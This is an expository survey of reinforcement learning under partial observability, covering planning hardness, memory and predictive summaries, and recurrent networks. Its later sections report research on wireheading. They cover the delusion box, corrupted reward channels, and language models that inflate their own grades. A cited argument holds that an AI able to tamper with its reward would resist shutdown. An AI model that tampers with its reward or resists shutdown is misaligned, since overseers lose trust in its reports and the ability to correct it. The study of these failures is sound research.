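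With ρ = 1/2, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is about one in a thousand. The planner could discard everything before the last correct guess, but it can't identify that guess, so it keeps a probability for each time the guess could have occurred, along with the recent actions and observations. This is enough to plan in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ, even if old information still matters. Finding the best ρ for a given sensor takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a related condition, which Dobson and colleagues then generalized.

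Decodability doesn't make learning easy. On the lock without a light, guessing "good" or "bad" by coin flip is right half the time, so ρ = 1/2, but the agent still has to search through a million combinations.

### When the agent sees part of the state

Some sensors show part of the state exactly and nothing of the rest. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) describes the state as a list of components and lets the agent inspect a limited number of them at each step. For example, a radio user can test a few channels before transmitting on one, and a car can check the traffic on only some roads.

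Shi and colleagues proved that an agent may be unable to work out the full state by inspecting different components at different times, even if it misses only one component at each step. Suppose the state of a lock is encoded in three bits that are redrawn at random at every step, with an even number of ones in the good state and an odd number in the bad state. Any two of the bits look like fair coin flips in both states, and the agent can't combine bits from different steps because they are redrawn in between.

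In Shi and colleagues' version of the lock, the right combination raises the chance of a final reward from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε. Finding it takes on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions available at each choice and H−1 is the number of choices. With two actions, 20 choices and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million episodes, up to a constant factor.

An agent no longer needs exponential experience to learn if it receives the complete state, even if only after each episode. A log that shows when the lock entered the bad state is as useful for learning the combination as seeing the state at the time. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) shows that polynomial experience is also enough if the agent can choose to measure the state.

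Shi and colleagues identify two classes in which partial inspection is enough. In the first, the agent also receives a noisy observation of the components it didn't inspect, and this observation meets a weakly revealing condition for those components alone. A radio user, for example, might estimate the untested channels from neighbouring frequencies. The algorithm is a version of OMLE that chooses what to inspect and then how to act. Its total loss compared with the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. With ten two-valued components, inspecting six per step instead of two reduces one factor in the bound on this loss from 65,536 to 256.

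The second class does not require noisy observations. Each component must change independently of the others, which excludes the three linked bits, and the agent may adapt its inspections only in restricted ways. The loss again grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

### Worst cases and real sensors

A worst-case result shows that some POMDPs are hard, and the ones used in the proofs are often peculiar. Golowich and colleagues point out that in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's simpler construction, which proves NP-hardness, the agent receives no information about the hidden state, a situation few robots face. Practical planners also do better than the theory might suggest. Heuristic search value iteration, which Fijalkow and colleagues mention, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best discounted return and narrows the gap as it runs. The user can see from the gap how far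 from optimal the current plan might be, although on some problems closing it would take impossibly long.

Real sensors may still fail the conditions behind the optimistic results. Random dropouts that blank a camera half the time only halve γ, but a camera that always works and can't see under a cup has γ = 0, because the image is the same wherever the ball is hidden. For the cart with the biased position sensor, the multi-step version of the condition also fails, however large m is. Shi and colleagues doubt that weakly revealing and similar conditions hold in many robotics and networking problems.

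A task can fail these conditions and still be easy. For example, the cart with the biased sensor can hold a steady speed without learning its position. The conditions can exclude many easy problems because they require the observations to distinguish all beliefs, even those that have the same best action.

Meeting them may not help much either, because the bounds depend on the number of states. Dividing each of a simulated humanoid's 67 readings into just ten levels gives 10⁶⁷ combinations, and an algorithm that is polynomial in that number is useless. The results for finite POMDPs are probably more useful for deciding which information is worth having. Golowich and colleagues note that a designer often can't change how a system behaves but can add or improve sensors. The reference switch on the cart's track is an example.

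## Using memory and predictions instead of the hidden state

A modeller can make any process Markov by defining its state as the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The next history is the current one plus one more action and one more observation, so its probability depends only on the current history and the latest action. The agent knows its own history, so it perceives this state in full even when its sensors are poor. Whether the agent faces hidden state therefore depends partly on how the designer defines the state.

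This objection is correct about optimal policies. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) write the Bellman equation with histories as states and get an optimal policy from it. They use the equation only for comparison, because it is not an efficient way to compute the policy.

Using the whole history as the state fails when the agent has to learn. The history gets longer at every step, so the agent never has the same history twice in one run. Q-learning finds the best policy of an MDP only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and here it visits each state at most once. Restarting the run helps little, because a robot with four actions and ten possible sensor readings has about 10¹⁶ possible histories after ten steps and will almost never repeat one. It can't apply what it learned after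 one history to another unless it has some way of treating the two as alike. Hutter accepts that the whole history is always a sufficient state, but calls learning from it "hard to impossible".

The agent therefore needs a summary that many histories share. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the position on the board is enough. In a trial of several treatments with unknown success rates, so is a count of each treatment's results, because their order doesn't matter. The task determines what the summary can leave out. Hutter points out that tiny details of an image are irrelevant to someone driving a car, but can distinguish an original painting from a copy.

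An agent state is a summary that the agent updates at every step from its previous value z, the latest action a and the new observation o′:

z′ = φ(z, a, o′)

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses this definition to compare many methods. A belief state fits the definition, but updating a belief requires a model of the environment, which the agent states below don't need.

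### Windows, counters and notes

A window is a list of the most recent observations and actions. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem remembers only its last two readings and opens a door when they agree. After "left", "right", "right", it acts as if the tiger were on the right, although "right" leads by only one reading. This agent opens the tiger's door in 4.8% of rounds, and its average reward is 2.3 per round. An agent that waits for a lead of two readings makes that mistake in 3.0% of rounds and averages 4.0. A longer window makes the errors rarer, but a round can still produce more readings than the window holds.

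The agent can do better with less memory by keeping a count of "left" readings minus "right" readings. It opens a door when the count reaches 2 or −2, so five values are enough, however long the round lasts. This counter is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them. Such a controller can remember one event indefinitely, whereas a window drops everything after a fixed number of steps.

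The designer of the counter has to know what to count. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling let a program learn what to remember. The program perceives a few memory bits along with its sensor readings, and some of its actions change those bits. They compare this to putting a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work. In one test, a cart drives back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, and can't see whether it is loaded. One bit is enough, because the cart can set it at one end and clear it at the other.

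Adding memory enlarges the search for a policy. With four ordinary actions and three bits of memory, an agent that changes one bit at a time, as a separate action, has seven actions. If every ordinary action also sets all three bits, it has 4 × 8 = 32. Peshkin and colleagues usually prefer the smaller set, although each change to the memory then takes a step.

If the memory omits something relevant, the agent has the same problems as a memoryless one. Sinha and Mahajan give an example with a long row of states that produce only two observations. The right action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent one state along, while the wrong action earns −1 and sends it back to the start. Nothing in the environment is random, so an agent that tracks the time step can follow the correct sequence of actions for a return of 10 when γ = 0.9. The best fixed, deterministic rule based on the current observation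 gets 4.0, and letting the rule randomize hardly improves on that. They also proved that an agent with limited memory never needs to act at random if its rule can change from step to step.

### Describing the present by predictions

In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed a different kind of summary, the predictive state representation (PSR). It describes the present entirely by the probabilities of things the agent could observe next.

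A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, hear left, listen, hear left". Its prediction p(t | h) is the probability that the agent would receive those observations if it took those actions after history h. A set of tests q₁, …, qₖ gives a PSR if their predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test. The PSR is linear if each calculation is a weighted sum,

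p(t | h) = m₁ p(q₁ | h) + … + mₖ p(qₖ | h)

where the weights depend on the test t but not on the history. Every POMDP with n hidden states has a linear PSR with at most n tests.

The tiger problem has two hidden states, so two tests are enough. Let q be the probability that the agent will hear "left" if it listens now, so the probability of "right" is 1 − q. The chance of hearing "left" and then "right" is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 wherever the tiger is. The chance of hearing "left" twice is therefore q − 0.1275, which equals 0.8725q − 0.1275(1 − q), a weighted sum of the two test probabilities.

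The agent can update q without working out where the tiger is. To get the new probability of "left", it divides the probability of the two readings together by the probability of the one it has just heard:

after "left": q′ = (q − 0.1275) / q

after "right": q′ = 0.1275 / (1 − q)

At the start q is 0.5. It rises to 0.745 after one "left" and to 0.829 after two, and a "left" followed by a "right" brings it back to 0.5. These values match beliefs of 0.85, 0.97 and 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, so the agent has lost no information. It can estimate the one constant, 0.1275, by counting how often it hears "left" and then "right" when it listens twice in a row. To estimate the 85% accuracy directly, it would have to find out where the tiger was each time.

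Subramanian and colleagues point out that a PSR predicts observations but not necessarily rewards. An agent that chooses actions must also learn the rewards. In the tiger problem, the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is about 157q − 124, and the agent can fit this line to the rewards it has received.

A PSR also omits hidden quantities that make no difference to any observation, such as the constant bias in the cart's position sensor. If the track has a wall or a reference switch, some tests depend on the bias, so the PSR has to account for it.

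Finding a good set of tests and estimating the weights from limited data is difficult. Hutter wrote in 2009 that PSRs still lacked proper learning algorithms. Several groups have since built learning programs on them, but most current work uses neural networks whose memory, unlike a PSR's state, can't be read directly as predictions.

### When a summary is good enough

Subramanian and colleagues give two conditions under which an agent state z loses nothing that matters for control. For every history h that leads to z, and every action a:

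- z predicts the next reward as well as the history does, so E[R | h, a] = r(z, a);
- z predicts its own next value as well as the history does, so P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a).

An agent state that meets both conditions is an information state. Its values are the states of an MDP, and the best policy for that MDP is optimal for the original problem.

An agent can meet the conditions without working out the hidden state or predicting everything it will observe. Suppose a robot works in a room where a television shows random pictures. If the pictures affect neither the reward nor anything else the robot needs to predict, its summary can leave them out.

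An information state may also be much simpler than a belief. In a standard maintenance problem, an agent can observe a machine's wear only by stopping it for inspection. A belief about the machine's condition depends on the probabilities of wear. Subramanian and colleagues instead use the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. An agent can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find a good policy.

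A learned summary will usually meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose its reward predictions are wrong by at most ε, and its predicted probabilities for the next summary by at most δ, where δ is a sum of absolute differences. Let ρ be half the difference between the largest and smallest values that the agent calculates, and let α be the largest error in those values. Each step contributes an error of at most ε from the reward and γδρ from the wrong probabilities, and errors in later values contribute at most γα. Therefore

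α ≤ ε + γδρ + γα, and so α ≤ (ε + γδρ) / (1 − γ)

The best achievable return and the actual return of the agent's policy are both within α of the calculated value. The agent therefore loses at most 2α by using the summary:

loss ≤ 2(ε + γδρ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and both errors are 0.01. The values lie between 0 and 10, so ρ is at most 5 and the loss is at most 1.1. With γ = 0.99, the same errors raise the limit to 101, which is no guarantee because no policy can earn more than 100. The actual loss may be far smaller, since the calculation assumes the worst possible error at every step.

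The theorem is probably more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee. A designer can train a network's memory to predict its own next value as well as to earn reward. Sinha and Mahajan report that, in the larger grid worlds they tested, adding such predictions significantly improved both recurrent Q-learning and a recurrent method that learns a policy directly. *AURA*, a 2026 design for fixed-size robot memory, adopts the same two conditions.

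Predicting the reward separately may be unnecessary. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves that a summary can predict the reward if it is sufficient for the optimal action values and can predict the next summary. This follows from the Bellman equation, in which the reward for an action equals the action's value minus the discounted value of what follows.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

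A recurrent neural network keeps its agent state as a list of numbers, and training can adjust the rule that updates them. In a GRU, the update for each number has the form

h′ = (1 − g)h + gc

For each number in its memory, the network uses the new observation and its old memory to compute a candidate value and a gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 keeps the old number, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the candidate. A linear recurrent unit (LRU) instead multiplies each stored number by a fixed factor and adds a weighted sum of the new inputs, without gates. A factor of 0.99 preserves 37% of an input after 100 steps, while a factor of 0.9 preserves almost none.

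A transformer keeps a window of past inputs and learns which of them to use at each step. Standard transformers compare every input in the window with every other, so doubling the window's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Around 2015, programs that learned video games usually relied on a short window of recent screens, and a well-known one, DQN, received the last four. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced one of DQN's layers with an LSTM, a recurrent network, and gave the new network a single screen at a time. They tested it on a version of Pong in which each screen was blank with probability one half. A player needs at least two visible screens to work out the ball's velocity. The last four screens include at least two visible ones only 69% of the time, while the last ten do so 99% of the time.

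Hausknecht and Stone therefore compared the LSTM with a version of DQN that received ten screens, and trained the LSTM on sequences of the same length. The LSTM did better on flickering Pong, but had no systematic advantage over a window of recent screens when learning other games. On nine games without flicker, it beat DQN in Frostbite (2,875 to 519), lost in Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923), and showed no significant difference in the other seven. Four screens reveal the state in these games, so memory probably does not explain either gap. When the screens began to flicker only after training, the LSTM kept a larger share of its original score than DQN did.

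Recurrent networks had a poor reputation for some years afterwards, because methods designed for particular kinds of POMDP usually beat them. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that these losses were often due to how the networks were implemented. They carefully chose a recurrent network's structure and training settings, then compared it with six specialized methods on 21 tasks from earlier papers. The recurrent network learned faster and reached a higher final score on 18 of the 21 tasks.

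Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in language processing but not in control. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) tested agents that must perform new tasks without further training. On a simulated walker with flickering observations, replacing the GRU with a transformer or with S4, another recent design, lowered performance in every case. Each memory could hold only 1,024 numbers, so the test doesn't show what a transformer could do with a much longer record. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the transformer's modest success in this field to the computation its comparisons require and its lack of a recurrent state.

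In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (October 2026), Wang, He and Jin examined how much of its memory an agent has to learn. They gave recurrent networks random weights and kept those weights fixed, training only the layers that process the memory's contents and, for tasks with images, the layers that process the image. The table compares these frozen memories with fully trained ones.

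| Test | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall of one bit (steps) | 128 | 128 | 512 | 256 |
| Average return on 18 small memory tasks | 0.435 | 0.386 | 0.458 | 0.464 |
| Average return on simulated bodies with positions or velocities hidden | 843 | 773 | 832 | 792 |
| Average return on four games played from images | 0.676 | 0.643 | 0.624 | 0.694 |

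The frozen agents had 47% to 70% fewer weights to train. They usually did slightly worse, but the frozen LRU did slightly better on the small memory tasks and the games.

An untrained memory can help recover the cart's velocity. Suppose the memory stores two running averages of the position readings. Every second, the first multiplies its old value by 0.5 and the second by 0.9. If the cart has been moving steadily at 0.3 metres per second for long enough, the first average lags 0.3 metres behind the current reading and the second lags 2.7 metres behind. The difference of 2.4 metres is eight times the distance the cart travels each second, so a trained layer only has to learn to subtract the second average from the first and divide by eight. A random network contains hundreds of such averages, and a trained layer can learn useful combinations of them.

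Training the layers that combine the stored numbers does improve performance. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers that follow each recurrent unit, the LRU's average on the 18 tasks fell from 0.464 to 0.392. They also cite an earlier study in which frozen networks failed at tasks that involve counting. The 2026 result therefore seems to show that current benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can store its recent past, and rarely whether it can learn what to keep. Choosing what to keep matters more when an agent's memory is small compared with what it observes.

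### Training with the true state, acting without it

Training can use a simulator's full state even if the finished agent will have only its sensors. Asymmetric actor-critic methods are one way to do this. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates returns so that training can favour actions that do better than expected. The critic can receive the true state because the robot needs only the actor after training. The actor receives only the history.

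A critic that takes only the state as input gives biased estimates. When the tiger is on the left, for example, an agent that has just heard "left" twice is about to open the right-hand door and earn 10, while one that has heard "right" twice is about to open the left-hand door and lose 100. The state is the same in both cases, so the critic also needs the agent's history to distinguish them.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how much experience such methods need. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the usual asymmetric method needs more than polynomial experience even when the sensors are informative. Because it does little computation per episode, it needs many episodes to solve a problem that requires a lot of computation. The paper's method uses the simulator's states to learn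 approximate beliefs from recent history, then averages the critic's estimates over those beliefs. With informative sensors, it needs only polynomial experience and quasi-polynomial computing time.

Another approach first trains a teacher policy that receives the full state, which is an ordinary MDP problem. A student policy then learns to choose the same actions from its history of observations. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues used this method to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In simulation, the teacher's inputs included the shape of the ground and its friction. The student received only a history of measurements from the robot's own body and joints. It controlled the real robot on mud, snow and rubble, none of which were included in its training.

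The method is reliable if the student can work out the state that the teacher sees. Cai and colleagues prove that polynomial amounts of data and computation are enough under two conditions. The first observation must identify the starting state, and each later state must follow from the previous state, the latest action and the new observation. A cart that always starts at rest and has an accurate position sensor meets both conditions, because the student can calculate the cart's velocity from then on. Rare errors in working out the state do limited harm. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If the student makes any such error in at most 0.1% of episodes, it loses at most 0.1 of a possible 100 on average.

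Imitating a teacher can fail if the state remains uncertain, even with unlimited data. Cai and colleagues prove this with an example that has one decision, two states, two observations and two actions. The student learns how often the teacher chooses each action after a given observation, but not how bad each mistake would be.

In the tiger problem, a teacher that sees the tiger opens the safe door immediately and never listens. A student that copies the teacher but can't see the tiger opens each door half the time at the start of a round, for an average reward of −45. The student could average 4.0 by listening first, but it can't learn to listen by copying a teacher that never does.

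## When actions change what the agent can perceive

A robot that turns its camera changes what it will see next. A POMDP can represent this by including the camera's direction in the state. But the modeller must specify the observation probabilities O before the agent starts, so the model covers only the sensor changes the modeller anticipated. Sensor changes can help the agent learn more about the world or make its observations false.

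### Choosing where to look

*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) describes a simulated robot that has to pick up a green block from a pile of coloured blocks. A full description of the pile would have a huge number of states, since 20 labelled blocks can form a single stack in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The robot instead looks at two objects at a time, using two markers that it can move between objects.

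The action marker determines where the robot grasps a block or puts one down, while the attention marker only gathers information. Through each marker, the agent perceives the marked object's colour and shape, how many blocks are on top of it, whether it is on the table, and whether the robot is holding it. These readings and a few general signals give the agent 20 bits of input. Eight of its actions move blocks or the action marker, and six move the attention marker.

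Looking at the wrong block can hide what the agent needs to know. If the attention marker points to a blue block, a pile with a free green block can look the same as one with the green block buried. If the marker points to the green block, the agent also receives the number of blocks above it, which distinguishes the two piles. The agent therefore has to learn where to look and what to do at the same time, because it can't judge its actions properly until it looks at the right block, and recognizing that block requires knowing something about the task.

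In this report, as in Whitehead and Ballard's *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990), "perceptual aliasing" occurs whenever an agent confuses different states, even if the same action is best in all of them. Confusing such states can still prevent the agent from learning the right policy.

Their example is a row of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with a goal after the last. Reaching the goal earns 5,000, so the agent should always move right. Positions 2 and 5 look the same to the agent, but with a discount factor of 0.8, their true values are 2,048 and 4,000. If the agent always moves right, one-step Q-learning gives their shared observation a value of about 2,690. Position 4, which leads to position 5, gets 0.8 times that value, or about 2,150.

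At position 3, the agent then finds a value of 2,690 on its left and 2,150 on its right, so it turns back. But position 2, on its left, only leads back to position 3. While the agent goes back and forth, it rarely reaches position 5, so the shared value falls until moving right looks better again. According to Whitehead and Ballard, the policy never stops changing in this way.

### Looking several times before acting

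Their solution adds a perceptual subcycle. After every action that affects the blocks, the agent makes four moves with its attention marker and collects up to five views of the same pile. It usually chooses the action with the highest value in any of these views. The method assumes that every pile has at least one consistent view, one that never represents piles with different best actions or different values.

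The algorithm detects inconsistent views by looking for values that are too high. The task is deterministic, so a consistent view always leads to the same return if the agent acts the same way afterwards. The value of an inconsistent view is an average over the piles it represents, so it is too high for some of them. Whenever the value of a chosen view and action exceeds the reward plus the discounted value of the next pile, the algorithm resets that value to zero so that the agent can choose another view.

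In each run, the agent faced 1,000 random piles of four blocks and gave up on a pile after 30 actions. Averaged over 200 runs, it eventually needed about 125% of the minimum number of steps. By the end of training, it failed on fewer than 5% of piles overall and on about 10% of those with three blocks on top of the green one. Part of the remaining gap came from the 10% of actions it chose at random. Adding up to 20 irrelevant blocks made the results only slightly worse, although some stacks were then too tall for the agent's sensors to count.

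The method is fragile if the world is at all random. If a stack falls over by accident, the algorithm may reset the value of a good view, which can set off a chain of resets. The agent also has no memory, so it can't combine what it saw in different views. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of nine lettered blocks that should spell "fruitcake". An agent with four markers can't confirm the spelling, because no single view shows all nine letters.

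*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) combines control of the agent's gaze with short-term memory. A simulated driver weaves through traffic on a four-lane highway, choosing where to look and when to change lanes. The task has over 21,000 world states and 2,500 possible observations, and the driver sometimes has to remember three steps. Treating every sequence of three observations as a separate state would require about 16 billion states. McCallum's algorithm, U-Tree, adds a distinction between states only if a statistical test shows that it helps predict reward. It needed 143 agent states and drove better than a policy that an expert had spent two hours writing.

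### The delusion box

A marker gives the agent different views of the world, but all of them are true. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that can replace its observations with anything it likes. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. The environment produces an observation o, the box runs a program d on it, and the agent receives d(o). The agent chooses d at every step as part of its action. At first the box passes on every observation unchanged.

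The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the agent's reward. Ring and Orseau compared four idealized agents based on AIXI.

| Agent | What it tries to obtain | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which is part of its observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Produces those observations |
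| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability the reinforcement learner assigns to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in every environment without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5.

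The knowledge-seeker behaves differently because it can't learn anything from observations that it wrote itself. It is the only one of the four agents that keeps seeking information from the outside world, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the most suitable design for a general AI. Their argument is informal and assumes that the knowledge-seeker already knows its true environment, so it gives less support for conclusions about one that is still learning.

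Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only alternative program always takes the same action and sets the box's output to zero. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box receives the maximum reward for as long as its original program survives, so maximizing reward and surviving become the same task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument about future AI systems. If a system could one day tamper with its reward, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, both before and after the tampering.

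*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes solving this by defining what the agent wants in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. A cleaning robot would then gain nothing by faking an image of a clean room, since its model would still contain the dirty one. The model has to be accurate, but the paper points out that an inaccurate one causes simpler failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. The solution works best if the agent understands that the delusion box is altering its observations. If false observations have already shaped its model, the agent may unknowingly pursue the wrong thing.

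### When only the reward is false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates false rewards from other problems of perception. In its corrupt reward MDP, the agent always knows the state, but the reward it observes in state s is C(s, R(s)), where R(s) is the true reward and C is an unknown corruption function. For example, a household robot may discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

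If the corruption function C can be any function, no agent can reliably do well. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible world, there is another in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent can't distinguish these two worlds, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 at each step, so it can't do well in both.

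Everitt and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its actual world. The worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The robot can't solve the problem by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

The difficulty remains even if only a few states have false rewards, most states are good, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can also do this badly, because it can check a state's reward only by visiting that state.

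The first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If reports are false in at most q states, the majority of reports collected from more than 2q states must be right. A single report from a state known to be safe is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can check every reward in one of these ways learns the true reward function in finite expected time. Careful human evaluations and stories about human values could meet this condition. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because the person's actions mainly give information about nearby states.

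The second remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra information. The agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than choosing the state with the highest observed reward. If good states are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold limits the average regret to about 0.06 per step.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step.

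| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. An agent that chooses with equal probability among the goal tiles and the false tile should earn 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilisers came fairly close with two or four goal tiles but did worse with one. In the one-goal case, the threshold made a large difference even though both thresholds admit the same two tiles. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to these grids because it assumes that high rewards are common.

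Everitt and colleagues left open what happens if the state is hidden too, or if the agent's own actions can change the corruption, as they can with a delusion box.

### Recent experiments with agents that can tamper

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies a POMDP in which the reward depends only on the observation, and some actions can change the observation without changing the state. Suppose one such action always produces the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r < 1. An agent that always tampers earns the maximum at every step, while an agent that works honestly for one step loses at least 1 − r and can never make up the loss. Tampering is therefore always the better choice.

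Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's average reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, but the measured quality was about 0.05. When an outside measure served as the reward instead, quality was about 0.20. The models' grades for summaries exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when those grades determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. More than half of the inflation therefore seems to be ordinary overconfidence. Tampering was also very easy, since a model only had to write a higher number.

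Tampering can prevent an agent from learning even when abandoning the task isn't the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent also had three "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. The agent observed the levels of these needs and received a reward when they fell. This reward couldn't total more than 0.75 per episode.

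Some of the agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The best plans Metoyer found used it once or twice and then reached the goal, for a total return of at least 1.46 on every layout checked. An agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75. But PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the extra action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

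The failed agents' choices stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed reset less often than a random agent would. Metoyer concludes only that PPO failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper. In one setting, agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while those with the needs and the reset action solved it in 1 of 20. Agents solved it in all 20 runs when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, but in only three when the penalty was 0.01. Limiting how much an agent can gain by tampering therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn its task.

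### Making the whole agent modifiable

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) describes a model, called an MDPEA, in which the environment can change an agent's sensors, actions and learning algorithm. An MDPEA is a tuple (S, A, T, R, P, Se, Br, γ). S, A, R and γ have the same roles as in an MDP. P is a set of perceptions, Se is a set of possible sensors, and Br is a set of possible "brains", or learning algorithms.

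Each agent consists of a brain, a set of actions and a set of sensors. A sensor computes a perception from the state, the agents and their rewards. The brain uses its perceptions, reward and available actions to produce an action and an updated brain for the next step. The transition function T then takes the state, the list of agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. T can therefore remove an agent's camera, damage its brain or create another agent.

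Miles tested the idea on a grid of 100 cells, in which an agent repeatedly walks to a goal. One cell contains "whisky", which permanently sets the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it acts at random 90% of the time. An ordinary Q-learning agent gets no warning before it steps on the cell and cannot recover afterwards.

In a second version, a "java" cell sets the exploration rate back to 0.05. Whisky leaves the agent's table of learned values intact, so Q-learning can learn to go to the java cell and then stay away from the whisky. A third version adds "soap", which erases the table. Q-learning fails here because soap also erases anything the agent has learned about avoiding it.

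Miles's algorithm, just-copy-it, tests each modification on a copy of the agent:

1. Use Q-learning, but avoid any action that would modify the agent.
2. On finding an untested modification, create a copy that receives it and can't make copies of its own.
3. Wait 1,000 steps while recording the copy's rewards, then delete the copy.
4. Accept the modification only if the copy earned more on average than the original had.

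The algorithm usually avoided the whisky and earned far more reward than Q-learning over 20,000 steps. In one run it accepted the whisky because the copy happened to earn more reward than the original. It also learned to avoid the soap. In other tests it accepted useful changes, such as longer legs that moved it two cells at a time. But it consistently rejected a camera that could see several cells away, because the extra observations made the copy's table too large to learn in the time allowed.

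In a second environment, the agent sorts files and can run programs it finds among them. One program gives it a faster sorting method, another removes its ability to sort, and a third erases its table. Just-copy-it ran the first and avoided the other two. A Q-learning agent that could run programs eventually lost its ability to sort.

These results depend on the designer giving the agent actions that create and delete copies, sensors that identify modifications before they happen, and a sensor that reads the copy's reward. The method also requires that modifications affect only the copy during the trial, so a soap that also erased the original's memory would defeat it. A change that did its damage after more than 1,000 steps would pass the test. The experiments show that an agent can judge modifications safely if it has a harmless way to try them, which real-world robots seldom have.

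### Could a larger POMDP do the same?

A modeller can argue that the POMDP only needs more states. If a robot may pick up a camera, the modeller can include two copies of every state, one with the camera and one without, and define O so that the first copy gives better observations. Miles calls this approach "ontologically problematic", because picking up the camera moves the robot to a completely separate set of states even though its actions still work as before. Similarly, a POMDP has to include from the start any actions that need a hammer, and give them no effect until the robot picks one up.

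For sensors and tools, this objection seems to be about convenience, since the larger POMDP makes the right predictions and Africa and Ting's proof shows that it can represent tampering as well. The extra states are still a practical problem. If a robot might have or lack each of ten parts, there are 1,024 times as many states, and a simple learning algorithm would have to learn to walk again for each combination of parts.

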